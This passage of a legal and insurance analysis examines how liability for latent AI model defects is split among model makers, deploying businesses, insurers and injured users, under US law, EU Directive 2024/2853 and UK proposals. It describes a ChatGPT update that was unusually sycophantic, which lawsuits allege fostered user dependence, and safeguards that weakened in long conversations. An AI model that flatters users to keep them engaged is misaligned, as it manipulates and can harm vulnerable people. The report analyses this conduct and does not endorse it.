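OpenAI released the update without having established that it was unusually sycophantic, so the defect was latent. The company had not run a dedicated test for sycophancy, and it had underrated the one sign that its testers noticed. A better testing programme would have dealt with the missing test, but acting on the testers' observation required someone with the authority to delay a release because of a vague concern.

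OpenAI deliberately chose most of the features named in the lawsuits, such as ChatGPT's memory, warm manner and round-the-clock availability, just as Tesla chose not to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. If these features are defects, OpenAI accepted them, although it may not have known how much harm they could do. The withdrawn update explains little of the alleged harm, because it was in use for less than a week and the earlier version that replaced it kept the features that the plaintiffs complain about.

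Sycophancy is harder to classify. OpenAI describes the April episode as an unintended result of training, while the states describe sycophancy as a way to keep users talking and make them dependent. Internal documents could show which account is closer to the truth, and the answer affects whether OpenAI could owe punitive damages as well as compensation.

Another fault may have gone undetected for longer. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Testers would not find this fault by asking one alarming question and checking the answer. They would have to continue a conversation for hours or days, as some of the people in these cases did.

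### What decides the maker's share

American law has no single answer to whether software is a product, because each state has its own law on the subject. Most courts have refused to apply product liability to ideas, words or images. Conway's order cites a Florida case in which a court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product, because the plaintiff blamed the app's design for distracting a driver. It also cites conflicting decisions on social media. The European Union has settled the question by legislation.

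Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to chatbots. But the *Garcia* ruling came from one trial judge and was based only on the allegations, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman raised the possibility that such early wins offer "false hope."

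The line between design and expression is also harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. A missing age check is plainly part of the design. Sycophancy also comes from the design, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. If courts treat it as expression, plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence and show what a reasonable maker would have tested, which is harder when the defect is latent.

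Causation is also an obstacle for plaintiffs. US courts have been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide without custody or control, such as a hospital has over a patient. In *Garcia*, Conway found no custody but held that releasing the app could create a duty because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. A plaintiff must still prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, and the maker can point to earlier illness or other troubles.

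Much depends on how precisely the maker had to foresee the harm. OpenAI says it could not have known what one gunman planned. Yao discusses the opposing view that a developer can foresee this kind of failure even if it cannot predict a particular instance. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but thinks it does not settle how to divide the blame. To divide it, Yao would rely mainly on the record of the conversation. Families who can access the user's account have this evidence from the start, whereas the Miami plaintiffs had to fight Tesla for crash data. However, the record does not show what OpenAI had tested.

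The terms of use may limit claims further. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for US consumers required most disputes to go to individual arbitration, a private process without a jury, and capped the company's liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. California courts generally do not let a maker use such terms to escape strict liability for injuries. Children can usually cancel their contracts, and a bystander like Adams never agreed to the terms. Even so, a mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15. Arbitration can also hide a latent defect, because other families may never see the evidence.

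These obstacles can make *s* very small even though users deal directly with the maker. Suppose a fault causes $5m of harm to each of 100 users. Twenty families sue, ten of them prove causation, and juries assign 60% of the blame to the company. The company pays $30m of the $500m in harm, so *s* is 0.06. If states then win $200m in penalties for the same fault, *s* rises to 0.46, although the users may receive none of that money.

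### Whether the makers' own insurance pays

Liability policies generally cover accidental injuries, and California law bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts. Insurers may therefore pay for a defect that nobody looked for, at least until they raise the company's premiums, but leave the company to pay for a dangerous feature it knowingly accepted. Civil penalties are usually uninsurable.

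Neither company's insurance policies appear to be public, and they may exclude AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Oregon alone is seeking almost seven times $300m. If Oregon won close to that amount, OpenAI would have to pay most of it from its own funds.

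## Businesses that deploy general AI models: narrow indemnities and insurers' exclusions

Many people use an AI model through a business that licenses it, such as a shop whose website answers questions with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If a hidden defect in the model harms a customer, the customer will usually claim against the shop. The shop can then try to recover the money from the model's maker under their contract, or from its own insurer. But the makers' standard contracts cover copyright and similar claims, not wrong answers, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. The shop may therefore bear nearly all the cost of a defect it could not have found.

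Suppose an online retailer of swimming-pool chemicals licenses a model for $50,000 a year and builds a customer service agent on it. The model has an undiscovered fault that occasionally makes it drop the word "not" when it summarises a long document. The agent reads a safety sheet and tells a customer she can mix two products. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages her lungs and causes $5m of harm.

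### The business answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, but Air Canada's policy did not allow refunds after travel. The airline argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had negligently misinformed him.

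Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply just as well to the pool retailer, which chose to let software answer safety questions on its behalf. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not show whether a supplier could have shared the blame, and C$812 would be too little to justify pursuing one.

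### What the makers' contracts cover

OpenAI's current agreement with business customers, dated 1 January 2026, limits OpenAI's liability to a year's fees and indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The fuller details below come from the May 2025 version of that agreement, from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November, and from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

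| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Maker indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims over the service or its output | Intellectual property claims over paid use of the service or its output |
| Main exclusions from that indemnity | Output the customer changed or combined with other products; ignored safety features; infringement the customer should have expected; trademark claims | Output the customer changed or combined with other technology; the customer's own data; infringement the customer should have expected; some patent and trademark claims |
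| Accuracy | No promise that content is accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects | No promise that output is accurate, complete or free of errors |
| Cap on other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
| Customer indemnifies maker for | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to use that breaches the agreement | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited uses |

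Neither maker's indemnity covers the injured pool owner's claim. Both contracts also exclude indirect and consequential losses, so if an arbitrator classed the damages the retailer paid her as such losses, the retailer might not recover even its $50,000 in fees.

Anthropic requires business customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Such a notice might help the retailer in court, but *Moffatt* suggests it would not always be enough. The notice also conflicts with the purpose of a customer service agent, since few people would ask it a question if they had to look up the answer anyway.

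OpenAI's terms are no more generous for agentic features. Users are responsible for supervising these features and for what they do on users' behalf, including purchases. OpenAI excludes trial versions of its products from its indemnities, and its 2025 agreement disclaims all liability for those versions. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which would help it blame a clinic that used them that way.

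The customer's promise to indemnify the maker may matter as much as the cap. If the injured woman sued OpenAI directly, the 2025 wording would let OpenAI ask the retailer to pay the damages and legal costs, because the claim relates to the retailer's application, and the cap does not limit what the retailer would owe. Anthropic's version is narrower but might still apply, because the safety sheet was an input. As with hospital software, a court might insist on clearer wording before letting a maker pass on the cost of its own negligence.

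Google and Microsoft also protect customers against copyright claims, and both did so before Anthropic followed near the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud covers claims over both its training data and its models' output. Google Cloud (2026) included its Gemini models in its April list of covered services. The protection applies only to paid use and ends if the customer keeps using the output after a rightsholder complains, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. In earlier terms, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, Google warned customers that its workplace AI might produce inaccurate output.

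OpenAI's indemnity for output has no cap, so makers will sometimes accept unlimited liability for a risk that they control and their customers cannot inspect. A hidden fault in a model is the same kind of risk. But a copyright owner would probably sue the maker anyway, so the indemnity may add little to the maker's costs. The cost of a wrong answer also depends on what each customer uses the model for. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that is harmless in a test environment but catastrophic in a regulated financial process. The pool retailer's dropped "not" might cost a bookshop nothing, yet the maker charges both businesses the same price for the same amount of text.

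### What the retailer's own insurance covers

A US business usually has general liability insurance, which pays for injuries and property damage it causes to others (Coverage A) and for "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation (Coverage B). This insurance generally does not cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's, which come under errors and omissions insurance. Cyber insurance mainly covers break-ins and lost data.

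Until recently few of these policies mentioned AI, so they often covered losses from it by default. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, estimates that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents still falls under such policies and that nobody has priced it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

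| ISO form | Policy it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, for goods already sold and work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

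According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses" such as text, images or code. The pool retailer's agent clearly meets this definition. CG 40 47 would remove the retailer's cover for the customer's injury, but CG 40 48 would not.

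The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect directors and the managers of benefit plans, so it is more relevant to financial losses. The exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which seems to include a spam filter or a credit-scoring system. It applies to the use of AI by "any person or entity", so a company could lose cover because of software its supplier used. Insurance Journal reports that it also excludes claims that a company failed to notice that someone else's material was made with AI.

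The ISO forms and Berkley's exclusion all remove cover for harm "arising out of" AI. Many US courts take that phrase to require only a loose causal connection, but courts also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* urges policyholders to rely on that principle. It also advises them to negotiate the removal of "arising out of" from their policies, or at least to add an exception for incidental uses of AI.

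Suppose a hotel uses a language model to draft its cleaning rota, the rota leaves out one corridor, and a guest slips there on a spilled drink. A court that read the exclusion broadly would find that the injury arose out of generative AI, while a narrow reading would treat it as an ordinary slip. The pool retailer has a weaker argument for coverage. It could say that the injury arose from the chemicals, but the customer mixed them because of the agent's answer. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the exclusions.

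Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an obvious exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers changing definitions and standard forms, which a business may notice only when it makes a claim. The law firm adds that cover usually depends on how the injured person frames the claim, not on the technology involved. The pool owner's lawyer might therefore do better to allege that the retailer put a poor warning on the bottle and to leave the agent out. If that worked, the insurer would pay, but nobody would raise the model's fault in the lawsuit, and the model's maker might not hear of it.

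### Approved exclusions and exclusions in use

US insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. LaPorte writes in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026) that regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, and that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those with approval. LaPorte is the marketing chief of a security company and gives no source for the figure.

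Even if the figure is right, approval only allows an insurer to use the wording, which it must then add to each policy, usually at renewal. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin had seen more filings and expected rapid adoption, but she thought competition might deter some insurers, because customers who use AI throughout their business will not want a policy that excludes it.

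Some of the more dramatic predictions come from people with a commercial interest in them. George Lewin-Smith, who co-founded Testudo, said that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. Testudo sells the cover that the exclusions remove. Its data was also used in a widely quoted count by the insurance broker Gallagher, in which AI lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, as Carrier Management notes. Patent, copyright and privacy claims each make up at least a tenth of those lawsuits, so the rise does not measure how often AI gives harmful answers.

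### Insurance for AI errors

Testudo planned to start selling its policy through the Lloyd's insurance market at the end of 2025. The policy covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI, for example in customer service. It pays for third parties' financial losses from negligent errors in AI output, and for injuries and property damage from relying on that output. It also covers defamation, copyright infringement and accidental disclosure of private data. It is a claims-made policy, which generally covers only claims made while it is in force. That can be a problem with a latent defect, because the harm may come to light years after the error.

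The pool retailer is close to Testudo's ideal customer. Companies that develop AI, or adapt a general model into a product to sell, are not ideal customers, because Testudo thinks they already have errors and omissions cover. Testudo promises not to subject customers to "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to buy but means Testudo will learn less about the systems it insures.

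The reinsurer Munich Re and Armilla, another Lloyd's business, also offer cover for generative AI. Fenwick describes such products as early-stage and not yet widely adopted. Some pay only for specified errors, so a company that swaps silent cover for an explicit AI policy can end up with less protection. No reliable figure for the size of the market appears to be public. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 90% of business leaders want insurance designed for advanced AI, and predicts that large companies could buy billions of dollars of it by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

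The report recommends that insurers require regular performance tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. This is more testing than Testudo requires. The report also suggests that insurers make a technical investigation a condition of settling large claims. It argues that insurers need these measures because they cannot rely on past claims when the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

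Xu and colleagues tested a way to price this insurance from records of what each agent did and what its user had at stake. In a simulated portfolio, charging every user of a product the same price was wrong by an average of $17,700 per episode, and their method cut the error to $569. When they applied the method to records of 1,000 real coding tasks, intervening when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a check reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Those losses are estimates from rules the researchers wrote, because insurers do not yet have enough real claims.

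These methods work best on what the business controls. An insurer could have required the pool retailer to have a person approve any answer about mixing chemicals, which would have prevented the injury whatever was wrong with the model. The insurer could not easily have found the model's fault without the maker's help.

Even the explicit policies may exclude latent defects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which argues for more AI insurance, recommends that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from failures at the companies that supply the models. Such an exclusion could apply to the pool retailer's loss.

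### A $5m injury under a $50,000 cap

Suppose the pool owner sues only the retailer and wins $5m. If a court would hold the retailer and the maker equally to blame, the maker's share *s* would be 0.5, and without a contract the retailer or its insurer could recover $2.5m from the maker. Under a contract that caps the maker's liability at 12 months' fees, they could recover at most $50,000. The table shows who bears the rest, excluding legal costs.

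| Situation | Customer bears | Retailer bears | Insurer bears | Maker bears | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers the injury in full | $0 | $0 | $4.95m | $50,000 | 0.01 |
| AI exclusion, retailer can pay | $0 | $4.95m | $0 | $50,000 | 0.01 |
| AI exclusion, retailer has only $1m | $3.95m | $1m | $0 | $50,000 | 0.01 |
| AI exclusion, retailer has only $1m, customer sues the maker too | $1.5m | $1m | $0 | $2.5m | 0.5 |

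In each of the first three situations, the maker pays 1% of the harm. The exclusion moves the other 99% from the insurer to the retailer and, if the retailer runs out of money, to the customer.

The last row assumes a state where each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. The customer never agreed to the cap, so she can recover the maker's full half, $2.5m. If the retailer had promised to indemnify the maker, the maker could try to claim that money back, which would reduce *s* to zero if the retailer were solvent, but it would recover little from a bankrupt one. An AI exclusion can therefore increase what the maker pays, because it gives an uncompensated victim a reason to sue the maker and leaves the maker with nobody to recover the money from.

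That depends on whether the customer can win. She would have to find out which model the retailer used and then, like the patients who sued over medical software, prove it was defective without being able to examine it. A lawyer might take the case for a share of the damages if the injury were worth $5m, but not if it were worth $20,000.

### What else goes when the insurer withdraws

When an insurer excludes AI, the injured person loses a reliable payer, and the maker no longer faces an insurer with the money and experience to pursue a claim. One claim capped at $50,000 would barely cover the cost of expert evidence, but the cap applies to each contract separately. If the same fault led to claims against 100 of an insurer's policyholders, each paying the maker $50,000 a year, the insurer could seek up to $5m. It might seek more under contracts with a higher cap, or by arguing gross negligence,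 as Delta does against CrowdStrike. Without a common insurer, 100 retailers might never learn that they had the same problem.

The contracts make it harder for them to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic require business customers to arbitrate disputes, usually in private, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. An insurer would also have to arbitrate on behalf of its policyholders, but it would see all their claims.

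Insurers can also act as inspectors. Before selling a policy, an insurer can ask what an AI agent is allowed to do and who checks it. Afterwards, it can look for patterns in claims, as motor and malpractice insurers can. An insurer that excludes AI has little reason to ask these questions and doesn't receive the claims.

### Why one fault can hit many policyholders

Insurers are cautious for several reasons. LaPorte emphasises that they lack past claims on which to base prices. Fenwick adds that AI systems are opaque and their failures hard to model. Lam argues that exclusions help businesses that use AI get insurance, because insurers that could not exclude AI might refuse to cover them at all. There are also signs that insurers have been too relaxed. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI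 risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls over autonomous agents.

The most serious problem is that a shared model can cause losses at many businesses at once. According to the same report, three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. Insurance works because most policyholders' losses are separate, so in any year the many who have no loss pay for the few who do. But a fault in a model is present everywhere businesses use it.

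Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $5m loss in a year. It expects ten losses, or $50m. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 is less than one in 500, so $100m would almost always cover the year's claims. Now suppose the only risk is a single model fault that has a 1% chance of appearing in a year and would hit all 1,000 businesses at once. The expected loss is still $50m a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $5bn, and otherwise pays nothing.

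Selling more policies solves the problem only if the losses are independent. Xu and colleagues show this with a short formula. Let *q* be the chance of the shared fault, and *D* the difference it makes to the average loss per policyholder. As the number of policyholders grows, the variance of that average approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)*D*²

instead of zero. With *q* = 0.01 and *D* = $5m, its square root, the standard deviation, is about $497,000. This measures how far the average loss per policyholder typically strays from the $50,000 the insurer expects.

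| Policyholders | Standard deviation of average loss, independent losses | Standard deviation of average loss, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $497,000 | $497,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $497,000 |
| 1,000 | $16,000 | $497,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $497,000 |

The example is extreme, because a real fault would rarely injure a customer of every business that used the model. But CrowdStrike's outage hit many businesses at once, and an insurer can become insolvent even if only some of its policyholders claim at the same time.

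This is a good argument for limiting what insurers pay for a single fault in a shared model, but a weaker one for excluding everything that arises out of AI. If the pool retailer had given its agent an out-of-date safety sheet, the mistake would have been the retailer's own and affected no other business. An insurer could cover that mistake as it covers an employee's carelessness. CG 40 47 excludes losses from both shared faults and a business's own mistakes, perhaps because an insurer handling a claim would struggle to tell them apart. A narrower exclusion would help many businesses but still leave them without cover for a latent defect in the model.

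Like CrowdStrike, the makers have the same reason to cap their liability. The risk therefore stays with the deployers, who are often smaller than the maker or the insurer and know less about the model than the maker does.

Xu and colleagues suggest limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop for losses from a shared fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and a mutual insurer for the companies that develop the most advanced models. With a public backstop, taxpayers would bear part of the cost of a defect in a developer's model. With a mutual funded by the developers, their industry would bear more of it. Each company would then pay partly for its rivals' faults, and would want to know how well they tested their models.

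## Strict liability for software in the European Union, and the British proposals

The injured pool customer could avoid the cap in the retailer's contract by suing the model's maker, but she would have to prove a defect in software she could not examine. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) would make that claim much easier. It treats software as a product, lets courts order makers to disclose evidence, and requires judges to presume a defect in some cases that are too complex for the victim to prove. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed similar changes to English law. Neither reform would do much for a business that loses only money, and both keep the development risk defence, which can excuse a maker from paying for the faults that are hardest to find.

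### When the new rules apply

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive on which Britain based its Consumer Protection Act 1987. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so a car sold in November 2026 could lead to claims under them until 2036.

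An update may bring an older product under the new rules. According to recital 40, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, a product counts as newly put on the market if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger.

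The deadline for member states to write the directive into national law is also 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many of the 27 will meet it. France adopted the 1985 directive almost ten years late. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Northern Ireland will adopt it too, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so someone injured by faulty software in Belfast may soon have a stronger claim than someone in Liverpool.

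### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 makes clear that this covers an AI system whether customers install it on a device or use it over the internet, and that its developer counts as the manufacturer. English and American courts have not settled either point.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's faults, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A free app can still count as commercial if its users provide personal data in exchange for it.

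Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the 1985 directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The European Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong answer is information too. The user could reply that the newspaper carried the advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced it. This dispute should matter less for a self-driving car, whose software acts on the world directly.

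Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Under recital 32, a maker whose design allows a product to behave unexpectedly should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when their concentration lapses, so Tesla would have found it harder to argue that McGee's inattention meant Autopilot was not defective.

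Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. If it did, a maker might hesitate to issue a fix for fear of creating evidence against itself.

### Provisions that raise the maker's share

Like British law, Article 11 gives a manufacturer a defence if the defect did not exist at the time of supply. But it removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through another company. Manufacturers of AI systems can usually do this, so they will remain responsible for faults that arise years after the sale. An owner who carelessly fails to install a safety update may recover less or nothing.

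The directive also makes evidence easier to get. In the Miami case, the plaintiffs needed a forensics specialist to recover the car's records. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The maker may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form the claimant can understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict access to trade secrets. These rules apply once a case has begun, so a patient like Erin Ralph, who wanted documents before deciding whether to sue, would still depend on national law.

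Article 10 requires the court to presume that a product was defective if the maker does not disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The same presumption applies if the product fails to log data as the law requires. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind it typically causes.

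The most important presumption for AI applies when the claimant has seen the maker's evidence but still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both. The court must then presume whatever she cannot prove, provided she shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

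Mello expects opaque models to have an advantage in American courts. The European rule could reverse that advantage, because a model's opacity helps the claimant qualify for the presumption. Under Recital 30, a court should also be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a software version is the same, so one successful claim could make later claims much cheaper to bring.

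Under Articles 12 and 13, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Another person's fault does not reduce what they owe the victim, though the victim's own fault can. If these rules had applied in Miami, Tesla would have owed the whole $129m in compensation, less whatever McGee had paid. With the $5m settlement assumed earlier, Tesla would have paid $124m, and its share *s* would have been 0.96 instead of 0.33, unless it recovered something from McGee.

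Article 15 prevents a maker from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. It also bars countries from capping that liability. The 1985 directive had let them set a cap of €70m or more on a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect. If a defect had caused €500m of injuries, a €70m cap would have limited *s* to 0.14.

Article 5 lets an insurer that has taken over the injured person's rights bring the claim. If the pool customer's health insurer paid €1m for her treatment, it could recover that sum from the model's maker regardless of the contractual cap, which would still bind the retailer's liability insurer.

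### Contracts still decide who pays last

The ban on contracting out protects only the injured person. Companies can still agree among themselves who will finally pay.

Suppose the pool accident happens in an EU country and causes €5m of harm. The retailer may count as a manufacturer too, because it built the agent and put its own name on it. If the court finds that the agent was defective because of the model, the customer can collect the full €5m from either company. Suppose national law would then divide the cost equally between them. How much each company ends up paying depends on whom she sues and the terms of the contract.

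| Who pays the customer | What happens between the companies | Maker finally pays | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Contract caps its claim against the maker at €50,000 | €50,000 | 0.01 |
| Maker | Retailer repays its half | €2.5m | 0.5 |
| Maker | Retailer had promised to indemnify the maker, and can pay | €0 | 0 |
| Maker | Retailer is bankrupt | €5m | 1 |

The directive makes the maker more likely to pay initially, but does not ensure that it bears the final cost. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the risks.

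A manufacturer that pays for a fault in someone else's software can normally try to recover the money from the supplier. Article 12 of the directive prevents this if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it released the software. Under EU law, such an enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10m, counting linked companies. Lawmakers wanted to encourage small software firms to innovate. If a 40-person start-up's model fails to detect a pedestrian who is then injured, a carmaker that agreed to such a waiver may bear the whole cost, even though the start-up was better able to find the fault. The pedestrian can still sue the start-up directly.

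### Losses and claims outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their own losses under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It has no minimum claim, whereas the 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property that people use only for work, or data they use even partly for work.

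The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Delta or Jake Moffatt, who lost only money because of a chatbot's error. Nor does it cover discrimination or breaches of privacy. If an insurer's software wrongly refused someone treatment, that person could claim for a resulting injury, but not for the unfairness of the decision.

The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped with claims that product liability doesn't cover, including those for discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that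 year. Fault-based claims therefore remain under each country's own law, usually without such disclosure orders or presumptions.

Time limits also protect makers. An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, regardless of what the person knew, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

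The longer period covers latent injuries, not latent defects. If a fault stays hidden in a car for 11 years and then causes a crash, the victim's injuries are obvious at once, so the ten-year limit applies. Only a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period. A routine update in the car's twelfth year could therefore introduce a dangerous fault without making the maker liable under the directive, even though the maker controls the software.

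### The development risk defence

To use the defence in Article 11(1)(e), the maker must prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the maker knew, so a company cannot use the defence just because its engineers had not read the research.

The word "accessible" comes from *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a dispute about how Britain had adopted the 1985 directive. An adviser to the European Court of Justice gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal, whose work a European producer could hardly have read. Machine translation has made that example less convincing. A more likely example of inaccessible knowledge today is a testing method that one AI company has developed and kept secret, since its competitors cannot be expected to know it.

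Neither the article nor the recital mentions cost. If a fault appears on average once in 10 million miles, a maker that simulates 100 million realistic miles is almost certain to find it. On a strict reading, the fault was discoverable even if no maker would have paid for that much testing. The maker would have a better argument if nobody knew that the dangerous situation needed to be simulated.

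Courts must also decide how specifically to describe the defect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The High Court in England rejected the defence because doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they had no test to find the infected bags. By that reasoning, a developer that knows language models sometimes drop the word "not" could not use the defence just because it could not predict which document would cause the error. The developer would try to describe the defect more narrowly, as an unknown interaction between two parts of its model.

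An example shows how the defence works for a product that its maker can update at any time. A self-driving car goes on sale in January 2027. In January 2031 it hits a pedestrian because its model fails to recognise people through heavy spray in low sun.

Suppose first that the fault was present in January 2027. The defence fails if a test that could reveal the fault was already known, even if this maker had not heard of it. If nobody discovers such a test until 2032, the defence succeeds and the pedestrian gets nothing from the maker under the directive.

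The case is harder if researchers publish a test for the defect in 2028, after the sale but before the crash. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". If the maker can choose between the two, it will choose the time of release, January 2027, and win. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests the maker must show that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as it could update the car. That reading fits better with the rest of the directive, which holds makers responsible for software they still control. It would also give makers a reason to run new tests on old models.

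Now suppose the car was sound in 2027 and an update in January 2029 introduced the fault. The maker cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, because Article 11(2) removes that defence for updates. But Article 11(2) does not remove the development risk defence, so the maker can still argue that the fault was undiscoverable. A court would probably start with what people knew in January 2029, because the fault did not exist in 2027. This is especially likely if the update was a substantial modification and so counted as a new release.

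| When a suitable test became known | Fault present at release in 2027 | Fault introduced by the 2029 update |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| 2028 | Depends on whether later knowledge counts | Defence probably fails |
| 2030 | Depends on whether later knowledge counts | Depends on whether later knowledge counts |
| 2032, after the crash | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |

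Member states can also remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and Spain did so for food and medicines. Article 18 lets countries keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026, but it is not yet clear which will. A country can also introduce a new rule removing the defence if the rule is limited to specific categories of products, serves a public interest and is proportionate, but it must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could therefore make the makers of self-driving cars or diagnostic AI pay for undiscoverable faults while keeping the defence for other software.

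### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission would extend the Consumer Protection Act's definition of a product to software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. This would remove doubt about whether updates count as products when British motor insurers try to recover money from a manufacturer. The definition would also include design features of social media and other online platforms, which American courts have had to separate from the content the platforms carry. A new framework for psychiatric harm could help people injured by chatbots.

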